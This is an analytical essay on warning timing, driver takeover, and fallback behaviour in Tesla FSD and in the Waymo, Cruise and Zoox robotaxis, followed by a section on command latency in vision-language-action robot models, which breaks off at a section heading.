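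Musk's question is a reasonable objection to radar if the software must choose one sensor to steer by, but a weaker one if radar serves as a monitor. The repaired 737 MAX can stop MCAS from acting when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, even though it cannot determine which is wrong. Similarly, a car could alert its driver and slow down when radar detects a vehicle that the cameras do not, without determining which is right. This would cause some false alarms, and the number would depend on the radar. The fact that people drive using their eyes does not prove that cameras are enough, because people slow down in fog, shade their eyes from the sun and still crash.

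### A time budget for the warning

The July letter turns the question of whether a warning comes in time into something measurable. For each type and severity of poor visibility that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA requested four intervals:

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The obscurity first comes into view | The system recognises it |
| Decision | The system recognises it | The system decides to stay engaged or disengage |
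| Alert | The system first detects it | The driver receives an alert |
| Disengagement | The driver receives an alert | The system disengages |

The decision and alert intervals overlap, so a designer should not add all four together. What matters most for safety is how long the driver has between the alert and the last moment at which braking can prevent a crash. For a car at constant speed v, with a stationary obstacle at distance D and braking a, the condition is

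t_recognition + t_alert + t_driver ≤ D/v − v/(2a)

Suppose glare hides a stopped vehicle 240 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour). The car would reach the vehicle in 8 seconds. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the driver must start braking at least 75 metres before the vehicle, which leaves 5.5 seconds for recognition, the alert and the driver's response. If recognition and the alert take 1 second, the driver has 4.5 seconds to respond.

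The regulator also asked what the car does before it disengages, such as slowing down. This can matter more than a faster alert. If the car in the example begins to slow at a gentle 2 metres per second squared when it alerts the driver, the driver has 10.3 seconds to respond instead of 4.5, because the slowing car covers less ground and needs a shorter distance to stop.

The letter also covers the confidence threshold for each alert, the conditions the monitor cannot recognise, and the time between the last alert and impact in each crash. Tesla's general answer on the four intervals was still due in August, but the company could postpone the crash-by-crash times and the thresholds, among other answers, to September.

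### How long drivers take to regain control

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation in a 2019 meta-analysis. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the alert included a sound or vibration.

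The average response time is a poor basis for a safety limit because many drivers are slower. Response times also varied more when the average was longer, so conditions that delayed the typical driver tended to produce more very late responses. Many experiments used simulators, where participants may expect something to happen. But some studies let drivers read or play games, so an attentive FSD driver should respond faster than those participants.

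Eriksson and Stanton measured takeovers without an emergency in a 2017 simulator study with 26 drivers. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. In the example with the stopped vehicle, these times would leave the monitor very different amounts of the 5.5 seconds:

| Driver's response time | Time left for recognition and alert |
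|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 4.6 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 6.1 seconds | None (0.6 seconds too late) |

The last two rows are somewhat pessimistic, because drivers respond faster when they see danger. But if an alert came one second before impact, which would fit the regulator's description of "immediately before", the average driver in the meta-analysis would not start braking before the crash.

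Braking is also easier than regaining full control. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. A system that relies on the driver to swerve around an obstacle should therefore allow more time than one that relies on the driver only to brake.

A 2024 update to Tesla's monitor may have made drivers less likely to respond quickly. According to NHTSA, the update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The meta-analysis suggests that drivers take over more slowly when an alert is only visual, especially if they are not looking at the screen. Tesla may have had a reason for the change, such as too many needless chimes, and NHTSA has asked the company for the evidence behind it.

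### Inattention and automation bias

The time budget assumes that the driver is ready to act, but the Tempe operator was watching a phone. In a 2021 study of Tesla drivers on real roads, Morando and colleagues found that 22 per cent of glances downwards or at the centre screen lasted longer than two seconds with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance, compared with 4 per cent in manual driving. A car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in two seconds.

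Drivers can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably until it met an obstacle it would not avoid. Twenty-one of them (28 per cent) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks only where the driver is looking would have rated these drivers as attentive.

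Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce, while those without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves, missed 3 per cent of the same events. The participants were students rather than professional pilots, but the result illustrates a risk for any warning system. If FSD's monitor usually alerts drivers in poor visibility, they may take the absence of an alert as evidence that the cameras are working.

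NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. Crashes with Autopilot show a similar pattern. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of that system in April 2024, it reported 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. In 19 of them, it had been visible for at least ten. Crash records leave out drivers who intervened successfully, so they cannot be used to calculate how often human supervision fails.

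Tesla requires an attentive driver in its manuals and states in a website footnote that FSD does not make the car autonomous. Other messages from the company weaken those instructions. The letter lists 15 examples, including a post by Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and a Tesla post that it can drive in a whiteout. When a driver asked whether they could now text while using FSD, Musk said yes, depending on the surrounding traffic. In 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defect investigations, warned Tesla that a new function could promote FSD to drowsy drivers. That would encourage people to use the system when they are least able to act as its fallback.

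### Unexpected braking

An oversensitive system can make a car brake when nothing is in the way, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA investigated this problem in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the investigation began in February 2022 with 354 complaints and covered about 416,000 cars. It later grew to cover 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, not counting duplicates, or one report for every 27 cars.

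Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) identifies no collisions, and the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low. It announced the closure on 2 July, the date of its letter about camera visibility.

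A calculation shows why most of these events ended safely. A car that loses 15 miles per hour in two seconds is braking at about 3.4 metres per second squared. If the driver behind does the same 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres. That is a small part of a 60-metre gap, but enough for a collision if the second car is 10 metres behind.

The case partly supports both sides of the radar dispute. Complaints began to rise in November 2021, and some of Tesla's data matched the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Publicity about the problem also increased the number of complaints. Tesla changed its software in February and March 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026 (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This suggests that a camera-only system can greatly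 reduce false braking, although some owners may have stopped complaining.

Reducing false alarms can also delay or prevent a needed response, as in Tempe. NHTSA has asked Tesla how each change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility affected misses. The closed case does not resolve that question, and NHTSA states that the closure does not rule out a safety defect.

### Two cars stopped on freeways

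Two deaths in October 2025 may have involved a more dangerous kind of false alarm or fallback. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, describes a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October. A lorry clipped it from behind and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Police did not know why the car had stopped.

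The second crash happened on 31 October, just after 3 a.m., on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A pickup hit another stationary Model 3 from behind and killed the Tesla's driver, according to Lambert's second report, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (2026). Lambert matched both crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In each filing, Tesla listed the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 miles per hour.

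These entries do not show that the software stopped either car. The reporting rule covers any crash in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla redacted the narrative and the software version in the Florida report. The software might have braked for an object that was not there, the driver might have pressed the brake, or the car might have developed a fault.

Another possibility is that the fallback worked as designed. According to Tesla's manuals, a car whose driver ignores repeated warnings turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. If a driver had fallen asleep or become ill, this could have left the car stopped in its lane. Stopping is better than continuing without supervision, but on a dark freeway the car could be hit from behind. Moving to the shoulder first would be safer, if the software can still detect the lanes and the vehicles around the car.

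The closed braking investigation is little help in choosing between these explanations. It covered cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, whereas both cars in these crashes were from 2020. The cars in the investigation's complaints had also slowed without stopping completely. Tesla told the regulator that it holds event-recorder and telematics data for both crashes, which may show whether the driver or the software applied the brakes.

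## Driverless cars that must bring themselves to safety, 2021 to 2026

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so when it cannot continue its trip, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself. Under the levels defined by SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, a Level 4 car must do this without human help, while a Level 3 car may first prompt a person to take over. The robotaxis of Waymo and Zoox (owned by Amazon) are Level 4, as were those of Cruise, a General Motors company that has since left the business.

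### Three ways to stop

A driverless car can stop where it is, pull over, or drive on to a safer place:

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Another vehicle hits the car from behind, or the car blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Also detection of lanes, free space and vehicles alongside | The car hits something beside or beneath it |
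| Continue to a safe place | Nearly all driving functions, perhaps at low speed | Another fault occurs on the way |

Reaching a safer stopping place requires more from a car that already has a fault. A car that has lost one of several cameras can probably drive slowly to a side street. If its main computer fails, a backup may only be able to brake along a path stored a moment earlier. Designers therefore have to match the manoeuvre to what still works, which requires diagnosing the fault correctly.

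### Regulation 157 and its successors

United Nations Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets numerical requirements for automated lane keeping in Level 3 cars on motorways. It originally allowed automated driving at up to 60 kilometres per hour. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 and permitted automated lane changes.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. A severe fault can justify starting the manoeuvre immediately. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A separate emergency manoeuvre allows harder braking when a collision is imminent.

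These limits determine how long the car must keep driving after it asks for help:

| Speed | Distance in the 10-second wait | Distance while braking at 4 m/s² | Total time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 14 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 19 seconds |

At motorway speed, the car travels more than half a kilometre between the takeover demand and a complete stop. Its sensing, steering and brakes must therefore keep working for about 19 seconds despite most single faults, even though a person is behind the wheel.

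Regulation 157 doesn't cover cars without a driver. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially for those made in small series. In January 2026, a United Nations working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft relies less on fixed numbers than Regulation 157 does. A manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and must report on how the cars perform in service. This approach suits robotaxis, because no single braking limit or waiting time fits every street, but it leaves more to the judgement of the authority assessing the safety case.

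### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. According to their report, which Cruise released in January 2024, the car dragged the pedestrian because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to clear the lane after side impacts. A camera on the car's left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify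 or track them.

The car finally stopped because a separate check, unrelated to detecting people, found its wheels turning at different speeds and treated this as a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

In its November 2023 recall filing, which covered 950 cars, Cruise said the defect was in the collision detection software. The car could pull over when it should have stayed where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The new software keeps the car stationary in such cases.

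If the car sped up and slowed down at steady rates, it covered the 20 feet in about three and a half seconds, barely enough time for a remote worker to open the video feed and understand it.

### A monitor for the fallback

Cruise's designers treated pulling over as the safe response, so the car began pulling over without checking whether moving was safe. A fallback that moves the car needs its own monitor, with a stricter rule than the one for ordinary driving. For example, the rule could require the car to stay still after an impact until it has accounted for everyone it was tracking just beforehand. If a pedestrian was a metre in front of the bumper and the car no longer detects her, the software should treat her as being under the car.

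The cost of this rule is a blocked lane. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped, C_move the harm of driving over that person and C_stay the expected harm of remaining in the lane. Moving is justified only if

p × C_move < C_stay

If moving would do 10,000 times as much harm as staying, the car should stay put unless the probability of that harm is below one in 10,000. The harm of staying, C_stay, is higher on a fast, dark freeway, which makes the choice harder.

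Zoox reported a related weakness to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in 2025. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could, in rare cases, move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Zoox argued that the risk did not extend to people knocked down by the car, because a separate, parallel system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. That system is closer to an independent monitor than anything Cruise had, but an alert helps only if staff have time to act on it. The car should also stay still until they reply.

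A pull-over can also cause damage after an ordinary crash. In one crash reported to NHTSA, another car slid across a freeway into a Waymo and spun it round. The Waymo twice pulled forward and to the right to get off the freeway, and its front left corner made contact again. Trying to leave the live lanes was reasonable, but a damaged car facing the wrong way should not rely on its usual pull-over manoeuvre.

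### A power cut and a queue for confirmation

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars held up traffic at junctions, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained the cause three days later. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

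A simple calculation shows how a modest number of requests can immobilise a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes half a minute, so the workers can answer 40 a minute. (Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, a similar ratio.) If each car normally asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive each minute and the queue stays short. In a power cut, each car might need help after every ten minutes of driving. Once the workers are fully occupied, the time a car stands still per request is

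time stopped = N/c − Z

where N is the number of cars, c is the number of requests answered per minute and Z is the driving time between requests.

| Situation in the power cut | Time stopped per request | Cars standing still at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 workers, a request every 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |
| 40 workers, a request every 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 200 |
| 20 workers, a request every 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 200 |

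Halving the number of requests for confirmation frees as many cars as doubling the staff, and it costs less. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. But some of the confirmations this removes may have prevented mistakes. A car also needs a rule for when no answer comes. After waiting a minute at a junction, for example, it could pull over and withdraw its request, which would clear the road and shorten the queue of requests.

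The three designs in the table rely on a working phone network. A long power cut can disable that too, and every car that depends on a remote answer would then wait without getting one.

### Smoke and floodwater

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, where firefighters had not yet put out cones. The Next Web reported in *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* that this happened in Las Vegas. Zoox reported in its filing for the recall of all 105 cars, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), that the car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. The firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

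Zoox described the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and released an update on 15 July. The rule that unconfirmed road counts as blocked would have slowed the car even if its software had no category for smoke. With the brakes and delays of the car in the Simplex example, a car could travel at up to 8.8 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour) with 10 metres of confirmed road ahead, and 5.7 metres per second with 5 metres. The rule would also slow cars in steam from a manhole or spray from a lorry, so operators would have to accept some needless delays.

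According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's flood recall involved cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they possibly could not cross. Slowing down first is sensible while the evidence is weak, but if the car still cannot confirm that the lane is passable when it reaches its stopping distance from the water, it has to stop.

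### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 followed a pattern of incident, restriction, software update and recurrence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymos pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
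| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates its software, resuming freeway service on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo releases an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three Waymos enter coned-off lanes |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways |

The first recall covered 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that swerves from one hazard into a lane full of workers has followed a rule that ranks the dangers wrongly. Designers of runtime assurance face the same problem of priority when an aircraft must avoid a hill and another aircraft at once.

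In a post quoted by SFist (2026), passenger Elliot Slade described such a drive, in which the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it. One passenger's account is weak evidence of the exact speed, but Waymo's filing also describes cars driving "at speed" in construction zones.

The June update improved recognition and changed the order of priorities. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which gives the software and remote staff more time to determine whether it is in one. Separately, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures. A schedule of roadworks is valuable because it does not depend on the car recognising cones, though it leaves out emergency closures and work that starts early.

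These measures were not enough. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November filing on the eight autumn incidents and the three that followed the new update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Waymo had no permanent remedy in late November, so it kept the cars off freeways in the interim. This fallback is crude, but it works even when the cars cannot recognise a closed lane.

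California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then halted freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof, before it lifts the ban, that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Several cars entered the same closures, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Every car runs the same software, so a closure that misleads one will probably mislead others.

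### Moving off too soon

Two other Waymo recalls concern cars that stopped correctly and then started again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reported that cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus could proceed while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations behind a new federal inquiry came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

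The November recall over hand signals follows the same pattern. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), which summarises the regulator's notice, a Waymo that had stopped for a police officer directing traffic might not stay stopped. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

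These failures suggest that permission to go should expire quickly, because the junction may no longer be clear a few seconds later. An instruction to stop should last until the car has good evidence that it no longer applies, such as a clear signal to proceed. Losing sight of the officer isn't enough. But the car could wait indefinitely if the officer has left, so after a minute or two it should ask a remote worker.

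### Police, firefighters and remote staff as override paths

People outside the car can override its software in several ways, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 exposed a weakness in each:

| Who | What they can command | How fast | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer at a junction | Stop or go, by hand signal | At once, if the software recognises the signal | A collision followed when the car lost sight of the officer |
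| Highway patrol | A lower speed across all lanes | Within seconds | A Waymo tried to pass |
| Firefighters | A road closure, with cones | After the time needed to place them | A Zoox arrived before the cones |
| Remote worker | An answer or a suggested path | Seconds to minutes, depending on the queue | Requests piled up in the power cut |
| Company safety committee | Withdrawal of the fleet from a type of road | A day in May 2026 | The problem returned after service resumed |

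The highway patrol case involved a traffic break on Interstate 280 on 6 November 2026. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, officers weave slowly across every lane with their lights on to hold back traffic while others clear the road ahead. The Waymo moved onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

Remote workers have limited control over the cars. Zoox told Barmann (*Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, 2026) that its service, which it calls teleguidance, is not remote control of the vehicle. Waymo's workers likewise answer questions and suggest paths, while the car's software does the driving. This is sensible, because steering over a mobile network would make safety depend on the connection. But the worker's advice must then pass through the same software that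 triggered the request for help.

Remote advice can be wrong as well as late. According to a preliminary NTSB report, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and queried a remote worker about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arm. The car had better evidence than the worker, so a car should be able to use its own sensor data to reject a remote answer that would release it from a stop.

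Hand signals, cones and flashing lights also can stop the car only if its perception software recognizes them. None of them is an independent override by the standard for a stop button, whose signal should not pass through the learned controller's own computer. The officer on Interstate 280 succeeded by getting in the car's way, which relied on obstacle avoidance, the function Waymo has tested most.

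An emergency stop that works from outside the car would be more independent, but it would also let a thief or a prankster stop any robotaxi, possibly with a passenger inside. Authenticated devices for emergency services would reduce that risk, but firefighters would have to carry and maintain them. Since July 2026, California has instead required companies to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds and, after an official marks out an area, to direct their fleets to leave or avoid it within two minutes. That is fast enough to keep more cars away from a fire, but far too slow to stop one that is already driving towards a hose.

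In July 2026, the top US road safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the transport department's warning that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

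### What the crash rates cover

These cars nonetheless have a very good crash record. Besides the 82 per cent reduction in injury-causing crashes, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, as Potter notes. These are the company's calculations, but US companies must report such crashes to the regulator, so outsiders can check the count. An earlier peer-reviewed study, published in 2025 by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 56.7 million miles. Another earlier study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found large reductions in liability claims, a measure that does not depend on police reports.

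The evidence is weaker for deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in Waymo's 270 million miles, so chance could explain much of any difference.

The evidence is also weaker for freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has suspended them twice since, so most of its miles come from ordinary streets. The company reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. Even if the incidents were independent, that record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a collision risk above about 24 per cent per incident. Several cars entered the same closures, so the evidence is weaker still. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often human drivers enter closed lanes by mistake, so a fair comparison is not yet possible.

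If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance by four minutes, the patient may die, and crash statistics would not record the death. A fleet with a low average risk can also fail badly on a single day, because its cars can all make the same mistake at once. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one on the same evening. A city could reasonably welcome robotaxis for their crash record and still require operators to show, in a drill with hundreds of cars, that the fleet can clear the streets when the traffic lights and the phone network fail together.

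## Robots run by large learned models, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, developers have been building models that let one robot attempt many different tasks. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into commands for a robot's joints or hand. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots. Google's RT-2 established the approach, and OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 followed. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for such models, reports that their success rates are 80 to 90 per cent on tasks from their training and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones.

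### Many commands from one image

These models are slow for robot control. A robot typically needs a new command every 20 to 50 milliseconds (*DiscreteRTC*, 2026), but a version of OpenVLA optimised for speed took 321 milliseconds per output on a server-grade processor (Black, Galliker and Levine, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, 2025). Many models therefore output a chunk, a sequence of future commands, for each image they process. Chunks also make the motion steadier, because the model does not choose a new approach at every step.

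The π0.5 model can produce a chunk of 50 commands at a time. A robot that uses 50 commands a second and carries out the whole chunk moves for one second based on a single image, and in that time a person's hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a metre. If the person and the robot are reaching for the same cup, the gripper may close on fingers that were nowhere near the cup in the image.

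The image is already old when the chunk starts, because the model needed time to process it. If processing takes δ seconds and the robot carries out s commands of Δt seconds each, the age of the image at the end is

age = δ + sΔt

With a delay of 0.1 seconds and all 50 commands used, the observation behind the commands is 1.1 seconds old by the end of the chunk. Many developers use only the first half of each chunk, which reduces the age to 0.6 seconds. Normal operation therefore includes one of the three warning signs, commands that persist after the evidence for them has gone.

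*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changed the scene during simulated tasks and counted how many outdated commands each robot carried out before it responded to a fresh image. The median was two for π0.5, four for OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, and seven for Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM.

### Shorter chunks

The obvious remedy is to use fewer commands from each image. However, this often made the robots in LIBERO-MAX worse at their tasks, even when the scene changed:

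| Model | Commands per image | Success, unchanged scene | Success, changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 2 | 21.9% | 10.8% |
| X-VLA | 16 | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| π0.5 | 2 | 74.1% | 61.1% |
| π0.5 | 8 | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2 | 61.2% | 41.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 12 | 65.5% | 53.2% |

One reason is waiting. *SR-VLA* (2026) gives the pause between chunks as

pause = max(0, T_inf − T_hidden)

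where T_inf is the time needed to prepare the next chunk and T_hidden is the part of it that overlaps with motion. If the robot stops to wait for each chunk, T_hidden is zero. With a preparation time of 0.1 seconds, a robot that uses 50 commands per chunk stands still for 9 per cent of the time. With five commands per chunk, it stands still for half the time, while the objects around it keep moving.

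Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found another reason in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*. They used π0.5 to control a robot arm that picked a red cube from a conveyor belt. One version of the model worked best with five commands per chunk, but a version with more training needed 15. With the second version, the arm barely moved at the start of each chunk. When the model replanned early, it received almost the same image and produced the same slow start, so the arm never got past it.

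Running the commands faster also shortens the time a chunk takes. On a belt moving at 5 centimetres per second, raising the rate from 20 to 30 commands a second increased the best method's successes from two to 14 out of 15 attempts. However, a faster arm needs a longer distance to stop, which offsets some of the safety margin gained.

### Replanning while moving

A robot can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one. In the conveyor experiment, with ten commands per chunk, policies that waited succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts and those that computed while moving in 60 to 75 per cent. (A policy is the model that chooses the robot's actions.)

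The difficulty is joining the chunks. If the old chunk takes the hand over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching between them jerks the arm, and averaging them can send the hand into the obstacle. When Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to a real two-armed robot, averaging made the robot shake so badly that its protective stop triggered.

Real-time chunking fixes the commands that the robot will carry out before the next chunk of commands is ready, and generates the rest of that chunk to fit them. The new chunk must match the old one closely at first and less closely further ahead. The method was compared with waiting for each new chunk and with averaging overlapping chunks, in 480 runs of tasks such as lighting a candle and folding shirts. Real-time chunking kept its speed and success despite the added delay, whereas the robot that waited slowed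 down steadily as the delay grew.

The drawback is that new evidence has no effect until the robot finishes the commands it has already committed to. With the longest delay tested, these were about 16 commands, or 0.32 seconds of motion. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 16 centimetres in that time. The bias towards the old plan is also undesirable in an emergency, when the robot should abandon that plan.

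With real-time chunking, the worst-case reaction time is longer than the 50 to 70 milliseconds π0 needs to compute a chunk. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives that computing time as the limit. If a person moves just after the camera takes an image, the robot can't respond until the camera takes another image and the model computes the next chunk. Even a model that starts a new computation as soon as the last one ends can take twice its computing time to respond. If it starts one only every 25 commands, with a delay of six commands, the wait can reach 0.62 seconds.

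### Limits on command age

A separate program next to the motors can label each command with the time of the image it was based on and discard the command once that image is too old. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software provide a validity period with each output, which the program could use as its age limit.

If the model computes continuously and takes δ to produce each chunk, the robot's commands are based on images between δ and 2δ old, so any limit below 2δ will interrupt the motion in every cycle. The shortest workable limit is 0.2 seconds for a model that takes 0.1 seconds per chunk, and 0.64 seconds for the OpenVLA version above. In 0.64 seconds, a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 32 centimetres. If the robot must respond faster than this near people, it needs a faster monitor that does not depend on the model.

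The robot also needs a fallback for when a command expires. Repeating the last position command holds the arm still, but repeating the last velocity command keeps it moving, and repeating the last torque command can make it speed up. Discarding old commands may also cause a jolt. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) notes that checking the timing of commands prevents a robot from replaying old ones but does not make successive chunks join smoothly.

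*PACT-VLA* (2026) addresses action chunks that are out of date before the robot starts them. It prepares several candidate chunks and uses a later image to choose the one that fits best. This takes extra computation, and every candidate may be unsafe if a person's hand has entered the robot's path.

A fixed limit also does not change with the distance to the nearest person. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) calculates the limit from the scene instead. In the simulated test, a mobile robot kept following its plan while a language model interpreted a corridor sign or a delivery request. In live runs on a small onboard computer, the model's thinking time ranged from about 26 to 93 seconds across four test conditions.

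The robot predicts each pedestrian's path and places a disc around the predicted position. The disc grows with time, and conformal prediction sets its size. The robot finds the latest moment, up to ten seconds ahead, at which it could begin braking and stay clear of every disc. It brakes at that moment, whether or not the language model has answered. A new plan has to pass the same check before the robot follows it.

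In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit a wall or a pedestrian while it was moving. The method reduced late arrivals by up to 64 per cent compared with standing still while the model was computing. But the simulated pedestrians never gave way, and they walked into the stopped robot in 23 per cent of the missions in the main trial and 32 per cent of the live missions. Real people would usually walk round it. The robot also received each pedestrian's exact position and speed, so the test didn't include perception errors.

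### Cancelling the rest of a chunk

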